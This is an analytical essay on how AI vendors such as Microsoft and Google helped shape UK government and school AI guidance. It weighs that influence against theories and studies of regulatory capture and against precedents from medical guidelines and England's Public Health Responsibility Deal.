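In December 2024 an MP asked what guidance civil servants had on using Microsoft's Copilot. The question referred to a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and the government's purchasing agency. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, pointed to the Framework, to which Microsoft had contributed (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2024)).

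In a similar case in April 2026, an MP asked whether schools and parents would be informed and asked for consent before primary pupils could use the AI features in Google Workspace for Education. The education minister Olivia Bailey referred to the school standards that Google had helped to develop, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026).

These answers show why a supplier might care about general guidance. When someone questions its product, the government can reply that rules exist. Those rules may still be useful, since the Framework lists Copilot among the tools that companies build into existing software and tells departments to find out what data such a tool can reach before they switch it on. The school standards are less help with the MP's question about consent. They require suppliers to indicate when a new feature changes a product's purpose, but the parental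 permission they require is for the commercial use of pupils' work.

Microsoft was also close to the officials responsible for the Framework. The Central Digital and Data Office's *Inside the largest global AI ‘hack’* (2024) describes an AI hackathon that the government's digital office ran with Microsoft and the consultancy PwC in November 2023, two months before the Framework came out. Amazon later praised the Framework as "timely and crucial" in AWS's *Demystifying generative AI for government*. This praise is weak evidence of the Framework's quality, because a supplier might welcome rules that are good or rules that are merely comfortable for it.

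### Choosing a supplier and leaving one

A supplier that helps with guidance might want its products mentioned. The Framework told civil servants that "Microsoft, Google or AWS may be appropriate" as the infrastructure for an AI system. The Playbook's three examples of platforms that run AI models for a customer come from Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. The acknowledgements list all of these companies.

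The innocent explanation for these examples is that they are some of the largest companies in the market, many departments already had accounts with them, and an official working alone would probably have chosen the same ones. The Playbook also includes a warning that does not help those companies sell their services: Microsoft, Amazon and IBM do not guarantee the security of other companies' models that run on their hosting platforms. Elsewhere it suggests that departments consider open-source models, which are easier to inspect.

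The Framework firmly recommended running working systems in the cloud, which suits companies that rent out cloud servers. But the government already had a policy of preferring the cloud, which the Framework cites.

Both documents list "consider strategies to avoid vendor lock-in" among 12 points to remember when drafting requirements, but neither list gives any strategies. A fuller version might have advised departments to estimate the cost of leaving before they sign, or to insist on being able to export their data and instructions in a format that a rival's system can read.

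Elsewhere, the Framework did advise developers to build systems that can switch between models or providers, and to use containers, which package software so that it can move to another company's servers. The Playbook moved most of the guidance on building systems into separate articles, so this advice may now be there. The Playbook also added that lawyers should consider how a project would pass to a new supplier.

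Buyers and sellers disagree about lock-in more than about almost anything else in these documents. It may get only one line because the suppliers resisted a longer passage. But the Framework notes that the government's procurement guidelines already cover the subject, so a busy official could also have seen no need to say more.

### Deciding not to use AI

The Framework listed six kinds of use to avoid, and the Playbook lists two.

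| Use to avoid | Framework, 2024 | Playbook, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated decisions on significant matters, such as someone's health | Yes | Yes, though the text now begins "be cautious" |
| High-risk uses in which AI acts on its own | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks that need an extremely fast response | Yes | Not on the list |
| Tasks that need highly accurate results | Yes | Not on the list |
| Decisions in which every step needs an explanation | Yes | Not on the list |
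| Specialist areas with little training data | Yes | Not on the list |

Much of this apparently large retreat is reorganisation. The Framework dealt with generative AI, which was slow and hard to explain, while the Playbook also covers simpler systems that can be fast and easy to inspect. Two of the missing warnings appear in other chapters: departments should avoid less explainable methods where explanation is essential, and they should not trust generative AI to produce facts.

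The Playbook is more direct than the Framework in one respect. Under the principle on choosing the right tool, it tells officials to be open to concluding that AI "is not the best solution", because established technology may solve the problem more easily. It also says a department must consider ending a project if the likely harm is too great. Suppliers had little to gain from either instruction. However, the Framework's second principle stated flatly that generative AI should not replace strategic decision-making, and the Playbook's second principle has no similar statement.

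### Stricter rules for products in English schools

The changes to the school rules are easier to judge. In January 2026 the Department for Education published a new version, *Generative AI* (2026), and it now calls its expectations "standards".

| Subject | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering harmful content | The filter can be part of the product or a separate add-on. | The supplier must build it into the product. | Stricter |
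| Help with schoolwork | No specific rule | By default, the product gives a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. | New duty |
| Time spent on the product | No specific rule | The product sets hard limits that pupils can't bypass. | New duty |
| Human-like behaviour | No specific rule | The product avoids phrases such as "I think", except in a few teaching exercises. | New duty |
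| Persuasion | No specific rule | The product doesn't flatter users or steer them towards paid options. | New duty |
| Advertising claims | No specific rule | Suppliers need robust evidence for their claims. | New duty |
| Commercial use of pupils' work | Suppliers need permission to use inputs and outputs. Asking a parent is best practice. | Suppliers need permission to use inputs. They must ask a parent if the pupil is under 18. | Mixed |

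The 2025 text described the outcomes products should achieve and left the method to suppliers. The new version often prescribes the method too, and some of its duties run against suppliers' commercial interests. For example, a company that counts active users has little reason to want a chatbot that ends the session or makes a pupil try the first step of an equation before it helps. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools in schools would not yet comply.

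The copyright rule is the exception. Suppose a pupil pastes a poem into a chatbot and gets back a rewritten version with comments. Under the 2025 text, the supplier needed permission before it used either the poem or the reply to improve its product. The specific duty in the 2026 text covers only the poem. This change is useful to companies, which can train new models on the replies of old ones. A company may have asked for it, or a government lawyer might have pointed out that it is often unclear who owns machine-generated text.

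Companies took part in both rounds. According to the Department for Education's slides, *Generative AI in Education* (2026), the department reviewed research, interviewed experts and held a ministerial roundtable with technology companies in 2024. In 2025 it interviewed more experts, and more than 1,000 pupils discussed AI in sessions at their schools. The slides mention no companies in the second round, but Teachmate (2026) wrote that its chief executive and its head of technology had worked with the department on the standards since the first version came out.

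Company influence on the mild version and pupil influence on the strict one may not fully explain the difference between them. Davies wrote that many of the changes reflected what pupils had said, although his organisation, Connected by Data, published the report on those discussions and has some reason to stress their influence. In her speech at the UK AI for Education Summit, Phillipson, the education secretary, gave other reasons. She cited prominent cases that had raised fears of a link between chatbots and self-harm, and research on how children come to trust machines that imitate people. She also said that her department had worked with "top tech firms like Google and Microsoft" on the first version.

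The second round shows that a government can tighten its rules with a vendor's help, but vendors' interests differ. Teachmate describes its platform as teacher-facing, and the new duties on schoolwork, time limits and mental health apply only to products for pupils. It could support those duties with little effect on its own business, while a company that sells an AI tutor would have to redesign its product.

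### From guidance to certification

The standards are still guidance, so a supplier that ignores them breaks no law unless another law contains the same duty. In November 2026, however, ministers announced a certification scheme for education technology, which the department will run itself. According to Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026), taking part may become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer. The proposals cover AI tutors, platforms for pupils with special needs and the systems schools use to manage their records (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

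If the scheme tests products against the present standards, the wording of those standards will matter much more. Somebody will have to decide, for instance, whether a pupil who types "x = 5?" has made a "genuine attempt". A company that helped choose that phrase, or later helps define it, could affect which of its rivals get a certificate.

In August 2026 the department also tried paying for a draft, awarding a consultancy a £300,000 contract to write national standards on how teachers should use AI (Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026)). A paid drafter answers to the department and doesn't need to sell a chatbot, but it may have other clients that do, so the department would still have to ask about them.

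### Who has to check what the AI produces

All these documents address human review in some way, but they differ in what a person has to check and how much of the work the vendor has to do.

| Document | What a person checks | Who does it | What the vendor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, 2024 | The AI's outputs, and every decision they feed into | Trained staff in the department | Reduces risks as required and shares relevant information |
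| Playbook, 2025 | High-risk decisions that AI has influenced | Staff in the department | The same |
| School standards, 2026 | Alerts about harmful content or distress, and reports on pupils' use | Teachers and the school's safeguarding lead | Builds the filters, detects distress, sends the alerts and tests the product |

Suppose a department uses an AI assistant to summarise 300 complaints from tenants and sort them by urgency, and one summary leaves out a gas leak. Under the Framework, a trained person should have reviewed the summary and validated its place in the queue. Under the Playbook, someone first has to decide whether the order of replies is a high-risk decision. If they decide it isn't, the fourth principle doesn't require anyone to validate it. In both cases the department answers for the mistake, because responsibility "always rests with the public organisation".

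The narrower duty makes AI cheaper to use, which helps both departments and vendors. It may also be more realistic, because the Playbook covers systems such as automatic passport gates, and no one could validate every decision they make. Even the Framework was inconsistent on this point. Its fourth principle called for a review of outputs, but a later chapter suggested that a person might check them "some or all of the time", depending on the cost.

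The department is held responsible because citizens need a public body that they can hold to account. A government that had never spoken to Microsoft would have written much the same rule, so the rule isn't evidence of vendor influence. Each document's audience also explains much of how it assigns responsibility. The Playbook is written for civil servants and can't bind Google, while the school standards are written for suppliers.

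The Playbook tells departments to set out a vendor's liability in the contract, which works if they can negotiate. If they accept standard terms, the vendor may have capped its liability, as Anthropic does in its terms for American schools. Civil servants must also follow "the provider's terms of use". That phrase makes each vendor's acceptable-use policy part of the government's own rules, including any changes the vendor makes later.

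In schools, the supplier is responsible for far more, but mainly for harmful content. If a pupil writes that no one will help her, the product should detect this and alert the school. The standards set no minimum for accuracy, so a supplier whose product gives the wrong date for a battle has broken no specific standard, although the standards do forbid a product to show unjustified confidence. Otherwise, checking accuracy is left to teachers, and the department's training for staff, *Interacting with generative AI in education* (2025), explains why they should check what AI tools produce.

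### A template written before governments ask for one

In the United States, companies that sell AI helped fund and advise on a template for school guidance. TeachAI, an initiative to help governments with AI in education, published its *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* in October 2023. TeachAI's *Schools Now Have Access to AI Guidance Toolkit Released by Education Leaders* (2023) credits five organisations as co-authors and mentions "input and review" from policymakers, teachers and "leading tech organizations".

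TeachAI is more open about who wrote its guidance than the British government is. TeachAI's *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (2025) names the ten people who wrote the original text, their organisations, and the person who drafted the update. According to the listed affiliations, none of the ten worked for a large AI company. One came from the European EdTech Alliance, a network of education-technology associations. Trade associations also helped with Lithuania's school guidelines.

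The companies are among TeachAI's donors and advisers. TeachAI (2024) thanks six donors, including Microsoft, the Adobe Foundation and the Gates Foundation, for money and for "expert insights" given in the advisory committee and working groups. According to TeachAI's *Steering Committee*, advisers give early comments on its publications. They include Adobe and the consultancy Accenture, but also AFT, a large teachers' union, and the association of school superintendents.

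On this evidence, Microsoft funded the toolkit and advised on it but did not draft it, so it was not a co-writer. Khan Academy is a closer case because, although it is a charity, it offers schools an AI tutor and belongs to the steering committee that sets TeachAI's strategy and gave feedback on the 2025 update.

Through a template, a company can influence education departments it has never dealt with. A department may copy a paragraph from the toolkit into its own guidance, and its officials can still truthfully say they never met with a company. Officials can address this fairly easily by looking up who funded a template and rewriting the parts where a funder has something to gain.

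### Tracing a sentence to its author

The word "outputs" disappeared from the school copyright duty at some point between January 2025 and January 2026. Comparing the published versions reveals the change but not who made it. The drafts from those months, with the comments on them, would show whether a company, a lawyer or an editor was responsible. The minutes of the 2024 roundtable might show what companies asked for and did not get, which no published version can show.

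Anyone can request such records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, though a department may withhold some policy discussions and commercial information. A government could also publish drafts while writing the guidance, as the EU did with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. These disclosures would not always embarrass the companies. For example, an engineer at one of them may have suggested the duty to build filters into school products, knowing how easily pupils get round an add-on.

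## What theory predicts and what studies of AI policymaking have found

Studies of AI policymaking have found that companies have a great deal of access to officials and some influence over rules, but they have found little direct evidence of harm. Companies with access do not always change the rules, and the changes they do win may not harm anyone. For example, even if Britain's unpublished drafts proved that a company had the word "outputs" removed from the school copyright duty, they would not show whether pupils are worse off.

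### Three theories of industry influence

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article has become identified with the idea of "regulatory capture", although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. ProMarket (2021) explains that companies are better organised than consumers to influence regulation. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they lobby, fund campaigns and offer officials jobs. Consumers are too scattered and poorly informed to do the same. Suppose a rule lets a vendor train new models on pupils' essays. The permission may be worth millions to the vendor, so it sends lawyers to the ministry. Each family loses so little that few parents would take time off work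 to object.

In the classic version of the theory, established companies seek strict rules because these can keep out smaller rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that companies calling for regulation often shape it to "convert public fears into private moats". On this view, a vendor that helped write a certification test would ask for checks that its own product already passes.

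The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss treat capture as something to prove case by case. In their *Introduction* to a 2013 volume on preventing capture, they require an accuser to show what the public interest called for, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still better than nothing. A co-written rule could therefore be weakly captured and still worth having. In their conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they add that capture "varies in both degree and kind" between agencies.

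The third theory is more hopeful about cooperation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can do better by cooperating than by fighting over every breach. But the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage capture. Their remedy, which they called tripartism, gives a public interest group access to everything the regulator sees, a place in the negotiations, and the power to take the company to court if the regulator won't. Other groups must be able to compete for that role, since a company could capture the group too. Utah's medical board had the expertise for this role in the Doctronic pilot but had no place in the negotiations.

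| Theory | What to expect when a vendor co-writes a rule | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler | The rule suits the vendor, perhaps at its rivals' expense. | Co-written rules that often cost the vendor money without hurting its rivals more |
| Carpenter and Moss | Results differ between agencies, so each case needs its own proof. | The same result almost everywhere |
| Ayres and Braithwaite | The rule is good if a third party with power takes part, and at risk of capture if none does. | Three-party rules that are no better than two-party ones |

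England's 2026 school standards are evidence against Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" primarily benefits the regulated industry, because they impose costly duties on an industry that helped to write them. They don't refute the claim, since the duties fall much more heavily on some vendors than on others. A second ProMarket essay, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, values his contribution but lists the sweeping "as a rule" first among five weaknesses.

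### The case for letting the vendor draft

The best argument for co-writing is that the vendor knows things officials can't easily find out, such as which filters fail and what changed in the last update. Even *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), a study of the dangers of industry influence by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, calls some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly when it gives regulators expertise and a better view of the technology. Without this knowledge, officials may write rules that nobody can follow. For example, if a ministry required a chatbot to give every pupil the same answer to the same question, schools would have to break the rule or give up the product, because chatbots normally vary their wording.

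A company could also write rules faster than a ministry. A ministry may spend a year consulting on guidance, by which time the company has replaced the model. The company could draft a rule in a week and revise it on the day it releases an update. An adequate rule now may help a teacher with a class in September more than a better one next summer.

A vendor can also fit the rule to the product. If a rule requires pupils to attempt a problem before seeing the solution, the company's engineers know whether the software can recognise an attempt, and can build the rule into the software so that teachers don't have to enforce it.

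Co-writing may also improve compliance, because a company that helped write a rule can hardly claim later that it was unclear or impossible to follow. The company may be more candid with officials it trusts. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed an American city official whose vendor gave imperfect but useful answers because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not suspect a trap.

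Excluding the vendor doesn't make the process neutral, because other groups with a stake in the rules can also lobby the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, law and the media among the established groups whose economic interests AI may threaten. By this reasoning, the doctors on Utah's medical board have a professional stake in who may renew prescriptions, though that doesn't make their objections wrong.

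Together these arguments make a strong case for involving vendors early and a reasonable case for letting them write the first draft. But someone who understands the product has to revise that draft, and a ministry that asks a vendor for a draft because it lacks expert staff will also lack the staff to revise it.

A government could instead get its expertise from a third party. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that private regulators compete to oversee AI companies, and that the government supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. The paper acknowledges that the private regulators might help companies cheat, because they would be selling their services to the companies they oversee.

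### How companies reach policymakers

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | An example from the interviews |
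|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote their own voluntary safety policies as the starting point for law. |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at dinners. |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power steer what universities study. |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold what they know about their models' training data. |
| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". |
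| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for articles and host events with news outlets. |

These figures count the interviews that named a channel as important and do not measure how much it changed any rule. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to shut out competitors, and two of those doubted this applied to AI at the time. The experts thus shared Stigler's suspicion of industry, but not the classic expectation that big companies want strict regulation.

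One former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. A vendor with this motive could co-write an honest, workable rule that requires no change to its own practices.

The study is good evidence of access, but it relies on the experts' judgment to assess influence on particular rules. It doesn't measure harm. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before most AI rules existed.

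In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) later examined a more formal channel, the public comments that US agencies generally have to invite before they make a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. One theory of capture holds that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical evidence. If so, their comments should have contained a lot of it.

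Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Companies were no more likely than others to cite their own work, and 38 organisations, ten of them companies, accounted for more than half of all self-citations. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

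But a citation count doesn't measure the knowledge that gives a vendor its advantage. If a company writes that its own tests show a filter works, without linking to a source, it adds nothing to the count. A company that meets officials in private may not need to cite anything. Companies can therefore cite fewer sources than other organisations and still control what officials know about their products, a concern that came up in nine of Wei's interviews.

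Anyone can submit a public comment, but it is less clear whether comments change the text of rules. Tran and colleagues couldn't test this because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. They report that earlier research on US regulation is divided. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A newer study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups while rejecting their requests, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

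### Counting capture in the news

The experts Wei interviewed named agenda-setting more than any other channel, and much of it happens in public. Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for it in news reports. Their paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), presented at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories and reports 249 instances in 100 articles.

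The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection its own experts had compiled, and used them to test the list. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly in 21 articles, partly in 44 and not at all in 35. They then discussed every difference and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on.

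Such discussion corrects oversights, but the low initial agreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply. Some are also very broad. "Playing victim" covers a company's complaints about unfair rules, so a chief executive telling Reuters that a law is unfair counts as an instance even if no regulator is swayed. Other categories, such as bribery, are far more serious. The total of 249 instances is therefore a poor measure of how much capture there is.

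The choice of articles also affects the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the experts collected but in only 3% of the Reuters reports, partly because the experts had gathered articles about capture. Wire services also rarely report private meetings, so news reports are a poor way to measure what happens in private.

The articles are better for studying public argument. Nearly half of the 100 contained a narrative that the team saw as justifying capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. Politicians use these arguments too. In eight articles, the researchers found talk of competitiveness alongside a government that had adopted the industry's framing. The Salvadoran official who warned against "regulatory stagnation" made a similar argument. An official who already believes that rules slow progress may need little persuasion to let a vendor draft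 them.

Birhane and colleagues documented attempts at influence, some of them legal, but state that their results don't show whether any of these mechanisms affected a regulatory outcome. In a University of Edinburgh summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers also say they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

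Their list also covers co-writing poorly. It includes direct involvement in rule-making only if a company takes part without a clear legal mandate. Utah's agreement with Doctronic might not count because it has a basis in state law, even though the company drafted its own protocol.

### What vendors leave out

Kuehnert and colleagues studied a case closer to that of a government relying on a vendor's words. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a fact sheet that asks vendors 23 open questions about an AI product, including its purpose, its training data and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies use the sheet. The researchers scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

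The vendors wrote most fully about what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 sheets received the top score on that point. On training data, 22 received the lowest score. Some vendors wrote only that they had used "proprietary methods" or "tens of thousands of images". More than half of the sheets (21) gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. None of the vendors that reported results had tested the product on data that outsiders could obtain. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

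These omissions are a problem for anyone who writes usage rules from such material. Suppose a city wants a rule for a chatbot that answers residents' questions about building permits. The fact sheet will probably describe the intended use well enough to copy into the rule, but it probably won't show how often the chatbot is wrong, which the city needs to know to decide whether a clerk must check every answer or one in twenty.

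Vendors left things out for several reasons. Many saw the sheet as a way to advertise, since the coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable list. They also feared that competitors would read anything they gave to a government, because public records laws might force its release. Some could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about how that company had trained it.

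Officials used the sheets in different ways. Some hoped to judge quality from them but found too little information, so they often relied on general certificates, such as those for information security. One said she didn't care about the programming, only whether the product solved the problem. Others treated a vague answer as a reason to ask more. If a vendor wrote that people review the system's output to manage bias, an official could ask who reviews it and what they look for. The coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete, not whether it is accurate.

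Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets work better as the start of a conversation than as a test of quality, and recommend adding independent audits and trials. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and shared early findings with its members. That gave them a close view of how people use the sheets, and perhaps some sympathy for the project, but they did not score the sheets highly. The study shows how much control vendors have over the text that informs a purchase. It did not track the products after purchase, so it doesn't show that anyone bought a worse one or that residents were harmed.

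### Proving capture, and alleging it too easily

The finding that test results are missing is among the strongest in this research, because anyone with the sheets can check it. The industry arguments in news reports are weaker evidence. Neither amounts to capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard.

| What an accuser must show | Missing test results on fact sheets | Industry arguments in news reports |
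|---|---|---|
| What the public interest called for | Fairly clear: the coalition wanted evidence that products are suitable and safe. | Disputed, because some rules really do delay useful products. |
| A shift in policy away from it | Not shown. The coalition still asks for the results, and the study did not track what agencies bought. | Not examined |
| Industry's intent and action | Partly shown. Vendors said they hold back some details, but others lacked the information. | Companies made the arguments, but the study doesn't tie them to a decision. |

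A case that Birhane and colleagues mention in passing might come closer. They cite critics who argue that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI weakened its protections for human rights until these became optional. The AI Act lists protecting fundamental rights among its aims, which helps with the first requirement, and comparing the published drafts can show the shift. Companies took part in the drafting, but an accuser would still have to show that their requests caused the change, since the drafters may have had their own reasons.

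A case against Utah's agreement would fail on the second requirement because Doctronic's original application is confidential, so outsiders can't tell which way the text changed.

Some scholars doubt that anyone can meet this standard. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei's experts, for example, named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Carpenter and Moss concede in a footnote that probably no case satisfies their definition without controversy. They suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, came closest in the early 1970s, but find even that evidence weaker than people usually assume. A ProMarket essay on measurement notes that the field still lacks agreed measures of capture and unbiased people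 to apply them.

Critics have good reason to worry about loose accusations of capture. Tran and colleagues, citing Carpenter, point out that a rule can match an industry's wishes without any capture. Wei and colleagues warn that it is premature to call AI policy captured while the debate continues. They also question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture serve their own interests. For instance, a start-up that opposes licensing can call every licensing proposal a plot by its larger rivals. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where claims that taxi regulators were captured helped to legitimise the deregulation of the ride-for-hire trade.

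A strict standard such as Carpenter and Moss's can also miss real capture. If a ministry accepted all ten of a vendor's proposals and all ten were bad, nobody could prove capture without evidence such as internal emails. Birhane and colleagues quote a looser definition from the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro, under which capture occurs when agencies "consistently adopt" the policies that regulated companies favour. The ministry would meet that definition even if all ten proposals were good.

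Which definition of capture to use depends on what the finding would be used to justify. Anyone who accuses an official of serving a company, or wants to abolish a rule on those grounds, should have to meet something like Carpenter and Moss's standard. A ministry deciding whether a vendor's draft needs a second reader can act on much less evidence, because the vendor has a conflict of interest whether or not it has captured anyone.

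## What happened when other industries helped write their own rules

AI rules are so recent that researchers haven't measured most of their effects. Other industries have worked on rules with governments and professional bodies for much longer, and in a few cases researchers or investigators recorded what followed. Of the three cases covered here, only one is strictly co-writing, in which food and alcohol companies agreed public health pledges with the government in England. In the other two, doctors with ties to drug companies help write treatment guidelines, and Boeing employees checked the company's own aircraft on behalf of the US regulator.

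### Drug company money and treatment guidelines

Doctors use clinical guidelines to decide when to prescribe a drug, much as teachers might use a ministry's guidance to decide when to use a chatbot. Specialists usually write the guidelines, and many have accepted fees or grants from companies whose products they assess. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviews 21 studies that compared documents written with and without these conflicts of interest.

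They expressed the difference as a relative risk, which is the share of conflicted documents that favour a drug or device divided by the share of other documents that do. A value of 1 means no difference, and a higher value means conflicted documents are more often favourable.

| Type of document | Data the team could pool | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 studies, 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
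| Reports of advisory committees | 4 studies, 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 4 studies, 284 pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 4 studies, 457 reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

If 40 of every 100 guidelines by authors without conflicts recommend a drug, the best estimate is that about 50 of every 100 by authors with conflicts would do so, but the data are consistent with any number from 37 to 68. Because that range includes 40, conflicts may make no difference, or may even make authors slightly less likely to recommend the drug. But most of the range lies above 40, so conflicts may also make authors more likely to recommend it, and 86 guidelines are too few to settle the question.

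The evidence is firmer when the researchers pool all four types, because the interval then excludes 1. They hadn't planned that analysis, which weakens it a little. In their planned analysis of 17,816 individual votes on the FDA's advisory committees, members with a financial conflict were 14% more likely to favour approval, with an interval of 7% to 21%.

Apart from chance, another problem is that 15 of the 21 studies dealt inadequately with other differences between the documents they compared. For example, a very good cancer drug will attract favourable guidelines, and the leading experts on it will probably have run its trials with the manufacturer's money. Conflicts of interest and favourable guidelines would then go together even if the money influenced nobody. On the other hand, 11 studies may have understated the difference, because they relied only on the interests that authors disclosed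 and so may have counted some conflicted authors as independent.

Later studies have found less evidence that conflicts of interest are linked to approval. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, examined 476 votes by an FDA committee on gastrointestinal drugs and found no significant link. But only 33 of those votes came from members with a tie to the drug's maker. The confidence interval for their odds of voting yes runs from about half to more than double the odds for other members, so the study could easily have missed an effect of the size Nejstgaard found.

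A Japanese guideline on gout and high uric acid allowed a more direct comparison. Its rules let eight members with financial ties join the discussion but not vote. Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict*, asked these eight to cast trial votes on three questions about drugs that lower uric acid. The eight leaned the same way as the 18 voting members on all three questions and were stricter on two. Four of the eight firmly opposed the drugs for patients with heart failure, compared with two of the 18. But the eight knew that their votes would not count and that researchers would study them, which gave them a reason to appear strict. The two researchers who conceived the study had also received money from drug companies.

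Individual cases can look worse than these averages. In 2023 the American Academy of Pediatrics issued the first childhood obesity guidelines to recommend that doctors offer weight-loss drugs to adolescents. It had accepted about $2 million in sponsorship since 2012 from companies developing such drugs, according to *Caution is prescribed for American Academy of Paediatrics’ guidelines on weight loss* (2025), which also calls the evidence for the recommendation limited. The payments are a good reason to re-examine the guidelines, but they don't prove that the academy would have decided differently without the money.

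Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a longer version of the Nejstgaard review, advises readers to prefer guidelines by authors without financial conflicts and to treat others with caution. That is sensible even though the effect of conflicts is uncertain, because a reader who has both kinds loses little by choosing the one without conflicts. Some panels go further and restrict members who have conflicts.

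These guidelines resemble AI guidance quite closely as texts, since both advise professionals on whether to use a product. The conflicts of interest in the medical guidelines are milder, though. A specialist who once accepted a lecture fee can still work without the company, while a vendor's employee who drafts school guidance depends on the vendor for a salary. The employee's conflict probably matters more, but the review does not measure drafting by company staff separately. It also counts favourable recommendations rather than patients harmed.

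### Pledges that companies and ministers agreed together

England's Public Health Responsibility Deal is a closer match. The coalition government launched it in 2011 as a partnership with businesses, public bodies and charities, which made voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, argued that partnership would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", according to *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*. He also thought companies could reach people in ways the government could not.

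The alcohol network included producers and Britain's largest supermarket chains. In one pledge, companies promised that by December 2013 more than 80% of products on the shelf would have labels showing the alcohol content, official drinking guidelines and a pregnancy warning. In another, they promised clearer information in pubs and clubs.

Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, joined the early talks but refused to sign. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* lists their reasons: the alcohol industry's conflicts of interest, no clear consequences for companies that broke their commitments, and a focus on weak measures that suited the industry. For example, a brewer loses little by printing the number of units on a can, whereas a higher minimum price would affect sales directly.

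By leaving, the six bodies avoided endorsing pledges they considered weak, but the industry then faced fewer critics in the discussions. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture requires a third party with real power, whereas these organisations could apparently object or walk out but not block a pledge.

To judge such a deal, an evaluator has to separate what companies did because of it from what they would have done anyway. Suppose 60% of a supermarket's bottles already carry the label when it signs, and it was planning to reach 75%. If it reaches 80%, it can report that it kept its promise, but the deal added only five percentage points. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues applied this reasoning to the pledges on exercise in *Getting England to be more physically active* (2015). They reviewed the evidence that the promised measures work, then used the signatories' published plans and progress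 to assess whether the pledges had prompted action that companies would not otherwise have taken.

*The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, a later analysis by Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), set out to explain the deal's "lack of impact" in all four areas: alcohol, food, physical activity and workplace health. Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the deal, so the verdict rests partly on judgment. A company could reply that a pledge is useful even if the work had already started before it was made, because a public promise is awkward to abandon and may push slower rivals to follow. That would be a reason to record good practice, but it falls well short of Lansley's promise of faster progress than a law would bring.

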